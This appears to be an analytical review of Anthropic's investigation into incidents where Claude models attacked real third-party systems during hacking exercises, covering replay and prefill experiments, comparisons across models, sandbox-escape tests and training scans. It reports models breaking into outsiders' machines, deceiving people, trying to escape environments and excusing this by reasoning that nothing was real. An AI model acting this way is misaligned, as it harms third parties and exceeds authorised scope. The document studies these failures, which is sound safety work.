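The experiment doesn't establish that momentum is the reason. The three turns of work put more text between the reminder and the decision, and in them the model also acts as though the reminder didn't apply. Either could explain the decline. Replacing those turns with neutral text of the same length would show which one does. If the model then stopped 90% of the time, its own activity would explain the decline, and if it stopped 40% of the time, distance alone would.

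### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 did not doubt that its target was real. In answers to follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was a real business. But it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation to access the system, usually reasoning that the organisers had arranged this with the company. The same edits should therefore affect Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 differently, and Anthropic tested this by adding one item at a time to the transcript.

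| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A banner from the target saying that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record, which was further evidence that the company was real, made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model already knew. Evidence about permission cut its engagement from 69% to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless browsing. The published percentages are all multiples of one forty-eighth, which suggests 48 samples per row. If so, that drop is far too large to be chance, but the registration record could have had an effect of up to about 20 points in either direction without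 being detected.

The missing statement of scope and the model's tendency not to ask were both causes of this incident. When Anthropic replayed key moments, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of cases. Yet it could work out the answer when prompted. Whenever Anthropic asked who exactly had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded that it had none.

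Besides having a different message, the operator's note was more forceful than the banner and came in the user's turn rather than in a tool result from the site under attack. The remaining drop from 23% to zero could be due to either the wording or the authority of the source.

### The research model's lucky stop

Part of Anthropic's optimism in July came from the research model's run, in which the model recognised a real company and stopped. Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment, letting the model take up to ten more actions each time. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

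A model with a low chance of stopping at one point may still stop later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time, since 1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68. But if the same context keeps producing the same decision, the chances aren't independent, and the attack could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

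Further edits showed that the rare stops depended on evidence that the company was real. With a fictitious company name, the model never stopped. Anthropic also started the model's reasoning for it, a technique called prefilling. The model stopped in every replay when the prefilled sentence stated that the situation was real, and in none when it stated that the situation was simulated. With a neutral sentence, the model stopped in 14% of replays, compared with 5.5% without a prefill. This suggests that merely interrupting the model may make it a little more cautious, though the effect is small compared with the jump to 100%.

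The research model at least tested whether the internet was real. It used about 50,000 tokens to do so after its target went offline, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It labelled 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate instance that saw the items one at a time labelled 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of replays, so the original error was not due to chance. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted at least some bias every time Anthropic asked.

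The impossible task also contributed. The exercise software had shut the target down after 24 hours, and the model had no approved way to give up. When Anthropic added instructions that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When the replays started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of them. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, and did not give it permission to end the task. The model left the real systems alone but always went looking for other targets that might be simulated.

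The fourth incident involved a plainer fault in the scaffold. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command didn't work because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic has examined this case less closely and reports no replay with a working command. The research model's behaviour suggests that such a replay would often end with the agent quitting. Even so, the Opus 4.6 version never questioned whether it had permission, and it raised the possibility that its targets were unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

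### Other models at the same decision points

Anthropic then gave other Claude models the transcripts up to the point just before each harmful decision and sampled one turn. The table shows the approximate share of samples in which the model did not proceed.

| Model choosing the next action | Mythos 5's transcript | Research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model from the original incident | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
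| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

The context is the same within each column, so the differences must come from the models. This is good evidence that dispositions contributed. However, the original model's low scores make the evidence look stronger than it is, because Anthropic chose these moments for that model's failures. Opus 5's results also show why one transcript isn't enough, since it looks like the safest model in the first column but appears not to have improved at all in the second.

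Declining once may also just postpone the attack. If turns were independent, a model that holds back on 85% of them would have about an 80% chance of proceeding at least once in ten similar turns. The newer models were also continuing another model's work, which they may criticise more readily than their own.

### Rebuilding the situation from the start

A fairer test starts each model in a similar situation. Anthropic built capture-the-flag exercises that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Another model, the auditor, simulated the internet. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, 82% of the time. The figure was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Four older models, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, ranged from 21% to 39%, and Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate at 12%.

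Mythos 5 clearly stands out for bad behaviour, and since it wrote every step itself, it can't have been continuing something another model started. The rates themselves are less informative, because the auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real deployments combine an impossible task with unclear permission. In the UK AISI exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had rates of 1% or less, but Järviniemi and colleagues counted only attempts to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 had a far higher rate than these two newer models in both sets of tests, but the tests give very different estimates of how dangerous the newer models are.

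In every harmful run, the model had described something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Since the environment really was simulated, the newer models may have detected flaws in the simulation. This weakens the comparison with the original incidents, where the same conclusion was false.

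Anthropic also tested whether models would try to break out of their closed environments during ordinary programming work, to see whether the problem was confined to hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows rates of 70% for Sonnet 4.6 and 56% for Opus 4.6, so Mythos 5 looks similar to these older models on this test, although Anthropic describes it as the model most likely to try to break out.

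### Looking for the cause in training

If a disposition contributed, an investigator would want to know its origin. Anthropic focused on biased reasoning and wrote 12 scenarios to provoke it. A grader scored each run from 1 (no problem) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, most older models between 4.5 and 5.9, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 below 2.

These scores don't match the harmful-action rates well. Opus 4.6 was among the models with the most biased reasoning, yet it did severe harm in 21% of the simulated exercises, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Biased reasoning therefore can't fully explain why Mythos 5 had so high a rate. Greater persistence or skill might turn the same bias into more harm, but Anthropic reports no experiment that separates these factors.

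Next, Anthropic used language models to scan episodes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It looked for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, reasoned that it could break it, and then did so. The share of such episodes in Mythos 5's training was 3.4% early on, 1.7% midway and 2.0% near the end. The most common argument was that the tests would not check for a violation. Such arguments should have become more frequent if training had been rewarding them, but they did not.

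A narrower scan looked for the pattern seen in the incident, where a model excuses a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that nothing is real. The pattern appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, mostly in tasks that involved operating a simulated website or application. In some of these episodes, a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried workarounds such as guessing passwords or making up data. Within this group of tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 an anomaly here, but its chart has no early figures for other models, and Opus 5's late rate was higher, at 0.21%.

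Falling rates are fairly good evidence that this stage of training didn't steadily reinforce the habit. They don't rule out that the habit came from an earlier stage, or from a few rewarded episodes with wide effects. The scans also count only what the model wrote, so a model that learned to cut corners without explaining itself would appear to improve.

Anthropic offers another possible source. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. If it starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a simulation, a piece of evidence that is 100 times more likely on the real internet would raise the probability that the internet is real to only about 9%, and the model could reasonably remain sceptical. A second, equally strong and independent piece would raise it to about 91%. A strong expectation could therefore explain why Mythos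 5 misread its first few observations, but not why it continued to believe it was in a simulation for more than 1,000 actions.

Flawed training tasks are another suspected cause. In spring 2026, Anthropic had flagged over 10% of the environments in its production training for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It later trained a model on 80 environments known to allow cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did so. Flawed environments can therefore produce this kind of behaviour. Whether they did so in Mythos 5 is untested, because testing it would require retraining the model without them.

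Anthropic came closest to such a test by replaying part of training. It took a checkpoint of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained a second branch from it with more alignment environments. These environments include tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. The average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, about 2.8 at the end of the second branch, and 4.1 in the released Mythos 5.

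Anthropic originally trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early alignment environments and one without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation seen between earlier training runs. Employees also found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing those environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

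By the counterfactual test, too little alignment training looks like a cause of the biased reasoning. The evidence is limited to one training branch on each side, with no repeat to show how much two identical branches would differ. The scores also come from simulated scenarios, and Anthropic didn't report testing the improved branch in the incident itself. The result doesn't explain where the bias came from, since the model already had it at the checkpoint. Anthropic concludes that it found no single root cause.

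### How much each cause contributed

None of the four incidents could have happened without the open network connection. If the environments had been sealed as intended, the models could have reasoned just as badly without accessing anyone's computer. The July report was therefore right about what to repair first, but the open connection doesn't explain why a model chose to attack the systems it found.

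The context contributed most clearly in Opus 4.7's case, because a statement about permission was enough to stop the model. Giving the research model a way to abandon the broken task would often have prevented the attack. The false statement about internet access probably contributed too, but surprisingly, Anthropic reports no rerun with only that sentence removed, even though the July explanation rested on it. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the model finds a working connection.

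The evidence for a disposition is strongest for Mythos 5. It continued despite signs that its target was real, where other models usually held back. It also behaved worse than they did in new exercises. Opus 4.7's corresponding weakness was failing to ask about permission, and the research model's was reluctance to conclude that no legitimate target remained. None of these tendencies was the only cause, and Mythos 5 obeyed a fresh reminder nine times out of ten.

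### Limits and outside review

Several weaknesses in the methods could make the dispositions look stronger than they are. An edited transcript still contains everything the model did before the edit, so a replay may measure the model's consistency with its past misbehaviour. Implausible results from the simulated tools would have given a model better reason to call the environment simulated. Language models did most of the grading, and Anthropic could not check all of their output by hand. Anthropic's readings of the models' activations were inconclusive.

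Anthropic was also investigating its own product, and it chose which experiments to run and publish. It is reassuring that its second conclusion was less flattering than its first, and outsiders can check part of the analysis because Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues also found evidence of motivated reasoning in Mythos 5 in UK AISI's separate incident, which lends some support, though they worked closely with Anthropic.

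METR agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in question. The initial term was eight weeks, which would have ended on 4 November if work began when Anthropic announced the agreement. As of 23 November 2026, METR's updates included no report on these incidents.

METR published other reviews of Anthropic's work that autumn, but they don't fill the gap. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. If similar terms apply to the incident review, readers may learn METR's verdict without being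 able to check the experiments behind it.
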